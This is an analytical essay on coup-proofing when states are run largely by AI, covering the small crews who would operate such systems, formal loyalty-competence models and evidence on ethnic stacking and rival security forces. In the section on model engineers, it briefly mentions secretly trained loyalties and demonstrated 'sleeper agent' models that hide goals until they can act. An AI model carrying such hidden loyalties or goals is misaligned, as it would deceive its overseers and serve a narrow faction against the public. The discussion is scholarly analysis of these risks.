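# Coup-proofing and loyalist staffing of the few people who run automated states

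## Why rulers depend on their staff, and who remains after automation

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the measures a ruler takes to prevent the state's own armed or skilled personnel from overthrowing the regime. Rulers need these measures because they depend on other people to collect taxes, read intercepted mail, guard the palace and, in a crisis, fire on crowds. Any of these people may be disloyal, which here means refusing orders, leaking, sabotaging, plotting or fleeing. Insiders, meaning anyone with authorized access to a system, a weapon or secrets, are best placed to do these things.

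Several governments now want AI to do much of this work. A state that ran largely on software would still need an operating crew, meaning the people who build, maintain, authorize or direct its automated systems. That crew might be much smaller than the staff it replaced. It is unclear whether this would make a dictator safer, because a few dozen people are easy to watch but may be very hard to replace.

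### Why even a dictator needs cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes how rulers need personnel to use force, civil servants to run the administration, and a workforce to produce economic output. This dependence spreads power across society, even where the constitution gives all of it to one person.

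This limits what a ruler can order. Giving an order that the army refuses is worse than giving none, because everyone learns of the refusal, so a sensible dictator works out in advance what subordinates will accept. Opening an economy, for example, strengthens outsiders such as business owners and opposition leaders at the expense of the party officials and officers who control the state. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that where those elites are strong, a dictator cannot risk losing their support and facing a coup.

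Officials can limit even a ruler's power to inspect them. China's Zero Trust system cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was catching, according to the political scientist Seva Gunitsky in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

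Talented subordinates are more dangerous to a ruler, because the general best able to win wars is also the one best able to take the capital. Rulers therefore face a loyalty-competence trade-off between able subordinates, who can betray them more effectively, and loyal ones, who serve them less well. A closely related problem is the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler.

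### Coups and the usual defences

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove or replace its ruler, which excludes popular revolutions and foreign invasions. Edward Luttwak wrote in his 1969 handbook on coups that plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to cut the government off from the rest. Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria had three successful coups in 1949. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office in 1999. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), which starts from Luttwak's handbook, credits coup-proofing for this, a claim that needs testing on more than a handful of countries. Quinlivan also limits the term to action against *military* coups, which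 made sense when the insiders who threatened rulers were armed.

Loyal recruitment, one of four recurring coup-proofing tools, means putting people's attachment to the ruler, through family, party or debt, ahead of their skill. Some rulers have recruited abroad, as the Byzantine emperors did for their Varangian Guard. Gunitsky notes that in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi hired a firm run by the American military contractor Erik Prince, for about $500 million, to raise a battalion of foreigners that could put down revolts at home.

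Ethnic stacking is the practice of filling security posts with members of the ruler's own ethnic, sectarian or clan group. The group's size limits this practice. In Syria, the Asads' Alawite sect made up 12 percent of the population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants. Controlling a place in open conflict, as in Ulster, can take 20 per 1,000. Staffing an army this way is even harder, because filling the lower ranks of a single division takes a community of more than 70,000 people, even if every man of the right age serves.

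Counterbalancing means keeping separate armed forces outside the regular military's command so that each can resist the other. A colonel who wins over his brigade still has another army to fight. Internal surveillance uses several agencies to watch the army, the officials and one another. Each agency reports directly to the ruler, so no single security chief controls what the ruler hears. All of this is expensive, and Quinlivan counts funding it as a separate element of coup-proofing.

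### What automation changes

Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, says a ruler can use AI against unreliable staff in two ways, by watching officials more closely or by doing without them. Rulers have long watched their officials, but AI makes this cheaper. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, pointed out that nobody has to pay a program to monitor text messages. Doing without people is newer. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of her network's anchors do not exist, draw no salary and will never get arrested. Such anchors also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

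Automation also makes ethnic stacking easier, because a small group can fill a larger share of the posts that remain. Saddam Hussein's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, far too few to police the country. But it could have filled a twenty-person control room many times over, if enough of its members could do the job.

Some tasks can be automated sooner than others. Jie (Jason) Lian points out in the *Journal of Democracy* of October 2026 that a regime that can watch people still needs henchmen to coerce them, and henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Forethought expects that autonomous weapons and robots could eventually do this work, and that a ruler could then replace even the loyal supporters who had helped with the takeover. One prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky that the systems themselves would soon need no staff, which would leave rulers with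 no operating crew to depend on. Gunitsky does not expect this in the foreseeable future.

### The people who remain

Model engineers build the systems and retrain them as conditions change, so they influence which threats the software flags and what information reaches the ruler. An engineer who had struck a deal with a challenger could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at a critical moment. Gunitsky worries that the ruler could not detect this because the work is too technical for a ruler to judge. An engineer might also train in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. Researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought cites these, though it regards the leaders of AI projects as the greater danger.

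System administrators control accounts, servers and permissions, which gives them power even if they don't understand the model. Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, limits each user to the data that fits their role or clearance, so whoever administers such settings could give an outsider access or lock a general out. Acting alone, an administrator with full rights could probably also copy the data and erase the logs of the copying.

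People who hold keys or approval rights can mostly stop operations, not start them. One officer who refuses to approve a strike, or one keyholder who withholds a password, can block an operation. They can start one without permission only if a single approval is enough. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this by dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it. A keyholder may also be abroad. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls on June 30.

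Maintenance staff look after the power, cooling, cables and cameras. A technician acting alone could shut down a site or delay a repair. Spare capacity limits the harm, so this position probably gives one person the least leverage of any described here, but a group that stops work together has a lot.

The people who set targets and thresholds need no technical skill. Any system that predicts risk has to flag people above some cut-off, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains why the cut-off matters. If one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat and the system is 99 percent accurate, then among a million people it will catch 99 of the 100 real threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people. Raising the cut-off reduces the false alarms but misses more of the real plotters. An official who controls the cut-off could therefore hide a conspiracy by raising it, or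 by lowering it to create so many false alarms that the real plotters are hard to find. In a cruder case in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

### How few people it takes

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. The software draws on satellite and other sensor data, highlights possible targets and carries a strike request up the chain of command. With it, the Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than two thousand staff and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

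That is a hundredfold reduction, but the Corps achieved it in exercises, against practice targets. The figure of twenty also includes only the people in the cell and leaves out others they relied on. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build the software in 90-day cycles of development and testing. When a change in the weather degraded one algorithm, the soldiers went back to the developers to improve it.

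CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from another Washington think tank, repeats Probasco's comparison and adds wartime figures. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Automation has cut the number of people needed per target, but the number with access has grown, from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to an implied 80,000 or so a year later. Other parts of the chain can depend on far fewer suppliers. Maven's language-model functions ran on the models of one company, Anthropic, and after the two fell out in 2026, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael conceded that switching to another company's models was not easy.

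Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If twenty people split them evenly, each would have to make one every 72 seconds.

A regime also has to look after more people than the ones on shift. Gunitsky grants that a system may need only a few engineers, but a ruler cannot know in advance which few, and cannot train substitutes quickly. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in February 2022, the Kremlin tried to keep the whole pool of tech workers by deferring their conscription, subsidizing their mortgages and exempting their firms from taxes.

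### Plans and deployment

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, said that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, software that carries out chains of actions by itself. Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes a phased rollout, with ministers' performance judged partly on how fast they adopt it. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop that one of them called the operational start, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In late November, with half still the target, the Cabinet approved a strategy and endorsed a shared platform called FedAI, and the first 17 partners joined, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

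The UAE's target is also for half of government operations, which is not the same as half of the staff. The government plans to train more than 80,000 employees to work with these systems, and no one has announced plans to run them with a small staff. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services among the firms that will help. Some of the people who matter most may not be Emirati, since OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the country's flagship AI data centre.

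Russia's claim had less behind it. In April 2025 Maksut Shadayev, the minister of digital development, told a Moscow forum that AI could replace half of officials or even more, though not doctors or teachers, as www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* (2025) recorded. This was an opinion about what AI could do. Three months later his ministry drafted something much more modest, a voluntary trial on document processing, data management and HR work, which www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Service* (2025) describes. The draft kept AI away from state secrets and from socio-economic forecasting, on the grounds that nobody could pin an AI's mistake on a particular official. (A ruler needs someone to blame as well as someone to obey.)

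Some real use followed. In October 2026, CNews' *Дмитрий Григоренко* (2026) quoted a deputy prime minister on double-digit efficiency gains in the government's staff office. Job cuts were still only talk. The finance minister said AI might reduce the number of public employees, according to Life.ru's *ИИ уже работает в Минфине* (2026), and a week later a deputy speaker of the Duma proposed cutting a third of officials, according to Ананьева (2026), in *Даванков предложил сократить число чиновников на треть*.

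### Two hypotheses

The *small-crew hypothesis* is that a smaller staff is easier to vet, watch and pay. A ruler who depends on twenty engineers can investigate all their families, listen to all their calls and make them all rich. If the hypothesis is right, disloyalty should become rarer as screening gets closer, and supervisors should catch the warning signs in time. Small, closely screened groups that kept producing insiders who did serious harm would be evidence against it, especially if the screeners had noticed something wrong but let the person stay because they had no replacement.

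The *concentration hypothesis* is that each of the staff who remain after automation knows and controls more, so one disloyal act does more damage and the regime cannot easily dismiss someone it suspects. If this is right, there should be past cases in which only a few people understood a program and one of them crippled it or took it to a rival, and others in which rulers made concessions to staff they could not replace. The hypothesis would be weaker if such insiders mostly failed, either because locks and rules requiring a second person's approval stopped them or because successors took over within weeks.

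A smaller staff could make disloyalty less frequent but more damaging. As an invented example, if each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning disloyal in a given year, the chance of at least one case is about 86 percent among 2,000 people and 2 percent among 20. The expected number of cases falls a hundredfold, from 2 to 0.02. On those numbers, the small crew is safer only if a betrayal by one of its members does less than a hundred times the damage of a betrayal by one of the 2,000. The probabilities also depend on people deciding independently, and twenty colleagues who share a control room may not.

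## Formal models of loyalty, competence and crew size

People weigh up whether to betray a ruler, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is calculated as if disloyalty were random. Rulers can influence people's decisions by choosing whom to hire, what to pay and how much access to give, and they have reason to choose carefully. Coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002, according to a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026).

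Most game-theoretic models of the problem have two players, a ruler and one subordinate. Egorov and Sonin warn that such a game resembles a real dictatorship about as much as a game between an owner and a manager resembles a firm. It can show why one person stays loyal, but working out how a whole crew behaves requires further calculation. These models also leave out automation, while Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr's 2026 model of automation and repression covers workers, not the regime's staff.

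### Why able subordinates cost more

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents the best-known model. A ruler chooses how competent a chief minister, or vizier, to hire. An outside enemy then threatens the ruler, and the vizier uses private information about the enemy's strength to decide whether to stay loyal. A more competent vizier has more accurate information. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two explained that competent people notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides, so dictators generally prefer someone less able. He called it a "toy model", good for the general idea but bad for precise forecasts.

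The wage needed to keep a vizier loyal can rise steeply as the vizier gets better at predicting the ruler's fall. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ruler has a 20 percent chance of falling. A vizier who changes sides gets 10 only if the ruler falls, while a loyal vizier gets a wage only if the ruler survives. With no other information, the vizier will stay for a wage of 2.5. If the vizier also has a warning signal that is right 70 percent of the time, a warning raises the chance that the ruler will fall to 37 percent and the required wage to 5.8. If the signal is right 90 percent of the time, a warning raises the required wage to 22.5.

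The ruler does not want a completely incompetent vizier either. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) explains in its summary of the model that such a vizier could not tell whether the enemy was weak and would waste money as a result.

In an automated state, the people running the surveillance system would probably be best placed to tell when the regime is in trouble. If twenty people do the work of two thousand, each sees more of what is happening and can judge the danger better. The ruler could respond as the model predicts, by hiring less competent engineers, but they would still have to be competent enough to keep the software working.

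Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result by modeling subordinates' job prospects. In each period the dictator hires either a competent or an incompetent subordinate. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also does another job, such as running economic policy. If the dictator falls, a successor may hire people who are out of work. Less competent subordinates are more loyal, presumably because they have less to hope for from the next ruler. Dictators who care a lot about economic performance hire more competent subordinates and lose power sooner. Those who put more weight on the future hire incompetent subordinates more often.

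Scarce skills make it harder for a ruler to keep officials loyal. If only a few people can run the tax system, any successor will want them, so they have little to fear from a change of government. Automation also makes competence more valuable, which pushes dictators to hire abler people and, in Zakharov's model, shortens their reigns. But a rare skill only helps an engineer if somebody else wants it. If the opposition has promised to scrap a surveillance system, the one person who understands it may depend on the ruler as much as an unskilled loyalist does.

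*The Dictator's Inner Circle* fits a model to data on when cabinet ministers lose their posts. In that model, experienced subordinates are more useful to the leader but also more dangerous in a coup, and their ability to stage one grows with time in the job. A leader can sack a minister who has been around too long, but it's much harder to sack an engineer when nobody else can retrain the AI model.

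Rulers may also value loyalty more the longer they repress people. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat but makes losing power worse for the dictator, who then favors loyalty over competence even more. Repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler in this position might staff the control room with relatives just as the automated system became too complicated for them to run.

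### Ability multiplied by access

McMahon and Slantchev think the case for hiring incompetents is wrong and the usual statement of the guardianship dilemma is incomplete. In their model, the ruler picks a general, choosing the person's ability and social group, and decides how many military resources to hand over. Members of favoured groups get a larger benefit, b, from the present regime, on a scale from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling in person). The general sees all of this and decides whether to attempt a coup, which has a cost c. An outside threat of size T, foreign or domestic, then arrives, and whoever is in charge has to defeat it.

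The general's strength, s, is ability multiplied by resources. The chance of beating the outside threat is s/(s + T), and the chance of beating the ruler's own guards, whose strength is set at 1, is s/(s + 1). A loyal general has to win once and keeps b, so loyalty is worth b × s/(s + T). A rebel has to win twice and then gets everything, so a coup is worth s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c. Loyalty is at least as good when

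T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

Large threats therefore make generals more loyal, because a general who seizes power must then fight the war as ruler. For his graphs in *Protecting the State*, McMahon (2015) sets b to 0.25, c to 0.30 and the general's ability to 16 times the ruler's. With these values, a general of strength 4 who faces a threat of 4 gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. If the threat is only 1, the same general gets 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup.

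A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always avoid a coup. Against a threat of 4, the ideal strength to give this general is also 4, and the ruler can give it without risking a coup. Against a threat of 1, the ideal is 3, but the general is loyal only up to about 2.2, so the ruler keeps the army more than a quarter below its ideal strength and accepts a worse defence.

A ruler can misjudge how much to give the army when only the general knows how big the threat is. A ruler who expects a small threat gives the army few resources, so it stays loyal but may be too weak. A ruler who expects a large threat gives it more, and faces a coup if the threat turns out to be small. McMahon uses Mali to illustrate how threats outlast rulers. Soldiers overthrew the president there in March 2012, and the state still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight. The example fits the model awkwardly, because the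 rebellion was already under way and should have kept the soldiers loyal.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, an army with half the resources and a general twice as able fights equally well and is equally dangerous to the ruler. Because only the resources cost money, the ruler should always hire the ablest general available, preferably from a favoured group, and limit the danger by providing fewer resources. McMahon and Slantchev also question whether Egorov and Sonin's vizier is competent in the relevant sense, since his competence has nothing to do with the ability to beat the enemy.

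An operating crew's access is the equivalent of a general's troops, so the advice would be to hire the best engineers and give them narrow permissions. This works only if the ruler can cut someone's access without stopping their work. That gets harder as the crew shrinks, because fewer people have to hold the same permissions. An engineer who retrains a model has to be able to change it, whereas a general can manage with fewer tanks. Some access may be harmless, though. McMahon and Slantchev concede that submarines and fighter jets may help against foreign enemies but be of little use in a coup, and the same is probably true of software for forecasting harvests.

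If automated surveillance and repression crush the opposition, T falls, and so does the crew's fear of what would happen after a takeover. The ruler could then safely cut the crew's access only if the system could run with less of it.

Whether able people are worth the risk may depend on the ruler's own ability. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the threat comes from the deputy, who may become the next dictator. The ruler meets a candidate of random ability and decides whether to hire them. An incompetent ruler, such as Idi Amin, who often served as his own defence minister, may do best with no deputy. Most rulers who hire choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only very able rulers, such as Atatürk, can risk a very able deputy.

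Few dictators can train a neural network, so in technical matters most are closer to Amin. In Gehlbach's model, rulers also share less power when holding office is very lucrative, because a deputy is then more tempted to seize it. Automation could well make office more lucrative by letting the ruler control more of the state. A ruler might therefore want no technical deputy but be unable to run the state without one.

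### Standing aside

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, even a disloyal general must fight the outside threat. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds the option of not fighting. In this model, the ruler decides how far to put competence ahead of coup-proofing. A movement of outsiders then challenges the regime, and the army can defend the ruler, stage a coup or not fight.

Whether the army defends the ruler depends largely on how it would fare under the new regime. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler. Paine argues that this, more than the risk of a coup, is why dictators fear competent armies. He makes an exception for radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime's elite. Such a threat makes a competent army loyal, and rulers put competence first only when they face one.

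When this choice is added to McMahon's example, a small payoff can be enough to make the general stand aside. The general who faced a threat of 4 stayed loyal for an expected payoff of 0.125, but would stand aside if doing so were worth 0.15 because the rebels would keep most of the officers on. A bigger threat no longer guarantees loyalty, and may reduce it, since it makes defending the ruler less likely to succeed.

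This seems to me the most worrying of these models for a ruler with a small technical crew, because technicians can easily stand aside.

Crew members can betray the ruler without troops or a plan, simply by letting alerts pile up for a night or delaying a repair. A new government would still want the power grid and tax records working the next morning, and the fewer people who can manage that, the safer their jobs. The ruler's best response is to make the opposition hate the crew as much as it hates the regime, for instance by involving engineers personally in arrests.

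### When a small coalition is expensive

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out selectorate theory, which distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone who could in principle help choose the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. The leader divides revenue between public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards for the coalition. A challenger then makes a rival offer, and the coalition's members decide whether to switch.

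A challenger can promise a coalition member a large immediate reward for switching sides, but can't credibly promise a lasting place in the new coalition, because once in power the challenger can pick from the whole selectorate. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, a member who switches has roughly a W/S chance of a lasting place. The smaller W/S is, the riskier switching becomes, and the less the leader has to give members to keep them loyal.

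A simplified version of the model illustrates the amounts involved. It leaves out public goods and assumes that members value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's and that the challenger offers the coalition a full year's revenue. To keep a coalition of 20 in a selectorate of 20,000, the ruler has to spend about 10 percent of revenue each year. That share rises to 18 percent if only 40 people can do the coalition's jobs, 36 percent if only 25 can, and 100 percent if no one else can.

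On these assumptions, the total bill depends on W/S, not on W alone. Cutting the staff from 2,000 to 20 saves the ruler almost nothing if the number of qualified people falls by the same proportion, and raises the bill a great deal if it falls by more. So a ruler has good reason to train far more engineers than the state needs. Russia's attempt to keep its whole pool of tech workers after 2022 would also make sense for this reason. However, an operating crew counts as part of the winning coalition only if the regime can't survive without it. A ruler who still has a large conventional army also has other people to pay.

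### How fast the damage grows

The invented comparison between 2,000 staff and a crew of 20 generalizes to n people. If each has a yearly chance p of turning disloyal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected yearly loss is n × p × d, where d is the damage one disloyal person does.

With the same individual risk, the small crew is safer only if the damage each member can do grows by a smaller factor than the crew shrinks. If better vetting halves the individual risk, the crew of 20 stays safer until each member can do 200 times as much damage as a member of the larger crew.

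How much d grows depends on how the regime divides access. If 2,000 people each control an equal and separate part of the system, and 20 people later divide the same system equally, damage per person grows a hundredfold and the expected loss doesn't change. If each of the 2,000 already had access to the whole system, d can't grow, and a smaller crew is safer. The worst case for the ruler is replacing a large staff, in which colleagues could easily fill in for any one person, with a small crew in which nobody can, because damage per person may then grow much more than a hundredfold.

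Equal average losses can also carry very different risks. The large staff produces about two small betrayals a year, which gives the ruler's security service regular practice in dealing with them. The crew of 20 produces one about every 50 years, but it does a hundred times as much damage. Over a 30-year reign, the crew has a 45 percent chance of producing at least one betrayal. If a single betrayal would bring down the regime, the ruler will care much more about that chance than about the average. Cutting each member's annual risk of betrayal to one in 10,000 would lower it to about 6 percent, so vetting is very useful here if it works that well.

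### Finding accomplices

Some betrayals need more than one person. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each person a plotter approaches reports the plot with probability 0.3. A plotter who needs two accomplices recruits both without being reported 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A plotter who needs 29 succeeds about 0.003 percent of the time. The thirty-person plot would have the same odds as the three-person plot only if each person's chance of reporting it fell to about 2.4 percent.

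The size of an organization may by itself protect a ruler. McMahon and Slantchev raise the possibility that size kept the armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China out of politics, but they doubt that this matters for most countries, which don't have enough people for such large armies. If automation let three people do what once took thirty, it would remove that protection.

The ruler can lower the plotters' odds. Twenty people are easier to bug than two thousand, and a large enough reward might raise the chance of a report to 0.7, which cuts the three-person plot's odds to 9 percent. Rules requiring several people to act together also increase the number of accomplices a plotter needs. None of these measures makes a colleague more likely to report a lone saboteur, who has no accomplices to approach.

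### Colleagues who turn together

All of these calculations assume that people decide independently. But members of a small crew may well share a home town, a university, a clan and a boss, so whatever alienates one could alienate the rest.

Each person's average risk could stay at one in a thousand but be concentrated in rare bad years. In one year out of a hundred, an event such as a purge of the clan most of the crew belongs to raises each person's risk to 5 percent, and in all other years the risk is about 0.05 percent. The expected number of disloyal people is the same as before, but the chance that at least three of the 20 turn in the same year, enough for the small plot, rises from about one in 890,000 to about one in 1,300.

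A shared grievance also makes people less willing to report one another. If the chance of a report falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the three-person plot recruits successfully 81 percent of the time, and even the thirty-person plot does so nearly 5 percent of the time.

Ethnic stacking makes this problem worse. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the benefit b belongs to the general's whole group, so if a ruler draws every officer from one favoured group, they are all loyal for the same reason. If the ruler cuts that group's privileges, the condition for loyalty can fail for all of them at once. A ruler could recruit from several rival groups so that no single grievance affects everyone, but some of those groups would have less reason to be loyal.

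## Cross-national evidence on loyal recruitment and rival security forces

Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria more or less recruited their armies from several groups and kept those groups apart. Quinlivan found that each country had a large regular army for foreign wars and a smaller force, closer to the ruler, to stop the regular army from taking the capital.

### Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Saudi Arabia's National Guard, a second force older than the army, recruits from the tribes that stood by Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, when some of his fighters rebelled in 1929. The army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a region he conquered. In the 1970s the government chose to base the army in new military cities near the borders and to put Guard garrisons between it and the capital, so rebellious soldiers would have to get past the Guard to reach the king. By 1998 the Guard had eight brigades and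 the army nine. Pilots could fly over the Guard, but the air force often limited their range by restricting fuel on training flights.

Iraq's Baath Party kept files on its members' tribes, and Saddam Hussein used the files to put trusted men in key posts and sideline those he doubted. He also married two of his daughters to important officials, but both men defected. The regime built two parallel forces. The Popular Army, a party militia, grew to perhaps 650,000 during the war with Iran, but it had little training and often collapsed under attack. The Republican Guard, which Saddam increasingly filled with men from his home town of Tikrit, began that war as a single large brigade. The regime held it back from the initial invasion in September 1980 and sent it in only when the army could not clear the city of Khorramshahr. Even then, one unit went back to protect the capital. By 1998 the Guard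 had six divisions to the army's eighteen. A force that size could have staged its own coup, which is presumably why Saddam also had a Special Republican Guard of four brigades.

Syria's rulers gained a loyal officer corps after two decades in which factions of officers from different communities plotted with and against one another, and the losers left the army. Kurdish officers left after a coup in 1954, Sunnis after one in 1963, Druze after a failed coup of their own, and Isma'ilis by 1969. By the time Hafez al-Asad took sole power in 1970, his fellow Alawites held nearly all the principal positions. In 1998 Syria had a Republican Guard and a Special Forces command, of one division each, to counterbalance its nine regular divisions.

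A parallel force has to be strong enough and close enough to fight rebels around the palace, and it has to take its orders through a channel other than the defence ministry. Quinlivan argues that it does not have to be able to win a civil war, which two divisions could not have done against nine.

These three cases can't show how well such arrangements work, because all three regimes had survived when Quinlivan picked them. A ruler who used the same methods and fell would not be in the comparison. A regime can also prevent coups but fall in another way. A US-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in December 2024 while much of his army dispersed.

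### Fewer successful coups, but not fewer attempts

In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) makes the same complaint about much of the earlier research on counterbalancing. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries, and where it was deployed. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) presents the data, which cover 1960 to 2010.

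Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival security forces, but these rulers face just as many attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, according to a summary of De Bruin's research by Hamilton College, where she teaches.

Whether a rival security force makes the ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the number of attempts. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about 4 percent a year, and roughly half succeeded. An average ruler therefore has about a 2 percent chance each year of losing power in a coup. In a hypothetical case where a rival force cuts the success rate from 50 to 30 percent, attempts could rise to 6.7 percent a year before the ruler was worse off.

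De Bruin also studied sixteen coup attempts closely, twelve of which failed, to see why rival forces matter. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, the better explanation was that members of a presidential guard have a reason to fight because they expect a new regime to demote or disband them. The cases fitted much less well with the other explanation, that rival forces make plots harder to organize because their commanders rarely meet and a meeting looks suspicious.

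The kind of force seems to matter too. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Mali's president created a militia and fell to a coup in 1968. Leaders with presidential guards can still be overthrown, as Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah was in 1966 after creating one.

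A guard unit can still help a leader once a coup has started. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, looked at what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017. Plotters were more likely to win if they captured the leader, and less likely to capture a leader who already had a guard unit.

Researchers disagree about whether rival forces deter coup attempts. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) cites Powell's earlier study, in which stronger counterweights reduced both attempts and successes. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, says his own research left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wants to see the old and new measures of counterbalancing side by side. That comparison would be useful because the disagreement could come from what each researcher counts as a rival force, including whether a lightly armed militia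 counts the same as a tank division.

### Ethnic armies and purges

*The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset* (Harkness 2022) covers every African country from independence to 2018. *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021) reports that only 32.1 percent of leaders ethnically stacked their security institutions. The practice declined as countries democratized, and ethnicity has never been a driving force in the politics of many of them.

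In earlier work, including her book *When Soldiers Rebel* (2018), Harkness found that both building and dismantling an ethnic army provoke coups. To build one, a ruler has to push out officers from other groups, or stop promoting them, while they still command troops. Dismantling one threatens the officers who benefited from it. So the danger is greatest during the change, and a ruler who inherits a loyal ethnic army from a relative may never face it. Syria had repeated coups during the two decades when its factions were pushing one another out, and far fewer after one faction won.

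*The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* uses data on the Middle East from 1946 to 2013 to study coups and repression. It codes each ethnic group's share of the officer corps and of the ordinary soldiers separately, which may show more precisely who has to be loyal. Its results suggest that a group's place in the army can matter separately from its place in the rest of the state. If a ruler gives a minority several ministries but no battalions, the cabinet list overstates how much power the ruler has shared.

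Rulers also try to get loyal staff by removing disloyal ones, but this can backfire. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied all authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2004 and found that purges were associated with a higher risk of coups and elected legislatures with a lower one. They argue that a legislature gives powerful insiders a place to bargain, while a purge shrinks the ruler's base of support. But a ruler who has just discovered a plot will purge people, so some of those purges may have been responses to an existing coup risk.

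### Training officers

The models of the guardianship dilemma disagree about whether able subordinates are more dangerous. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) comes close to testing this with data from 1970 to 2009 on foreign officers who received US military training.

Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* reports that foreign military training is associated with more military-backed coup attempts. In the average case, the risk doubles from 1 to 2 percent a year. Over a twenty-year reign, that would raise the chance of at least one attempt from 18 to 33 percent.

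Savage and Caverley's explanation is that training strengthens the military relative to the regime in a way the ruler can't easily undo, because an officer's education can't be moved to the presidential guard. Foreign money and equipment also strengthen an army, but they free up funds the ruler can spend on coup-proofing. This is a problem for McMahon and Slantchev's advice to hire the ablest general and limit the general's resources, since here the extra ability seems to have been dangerous by itself.

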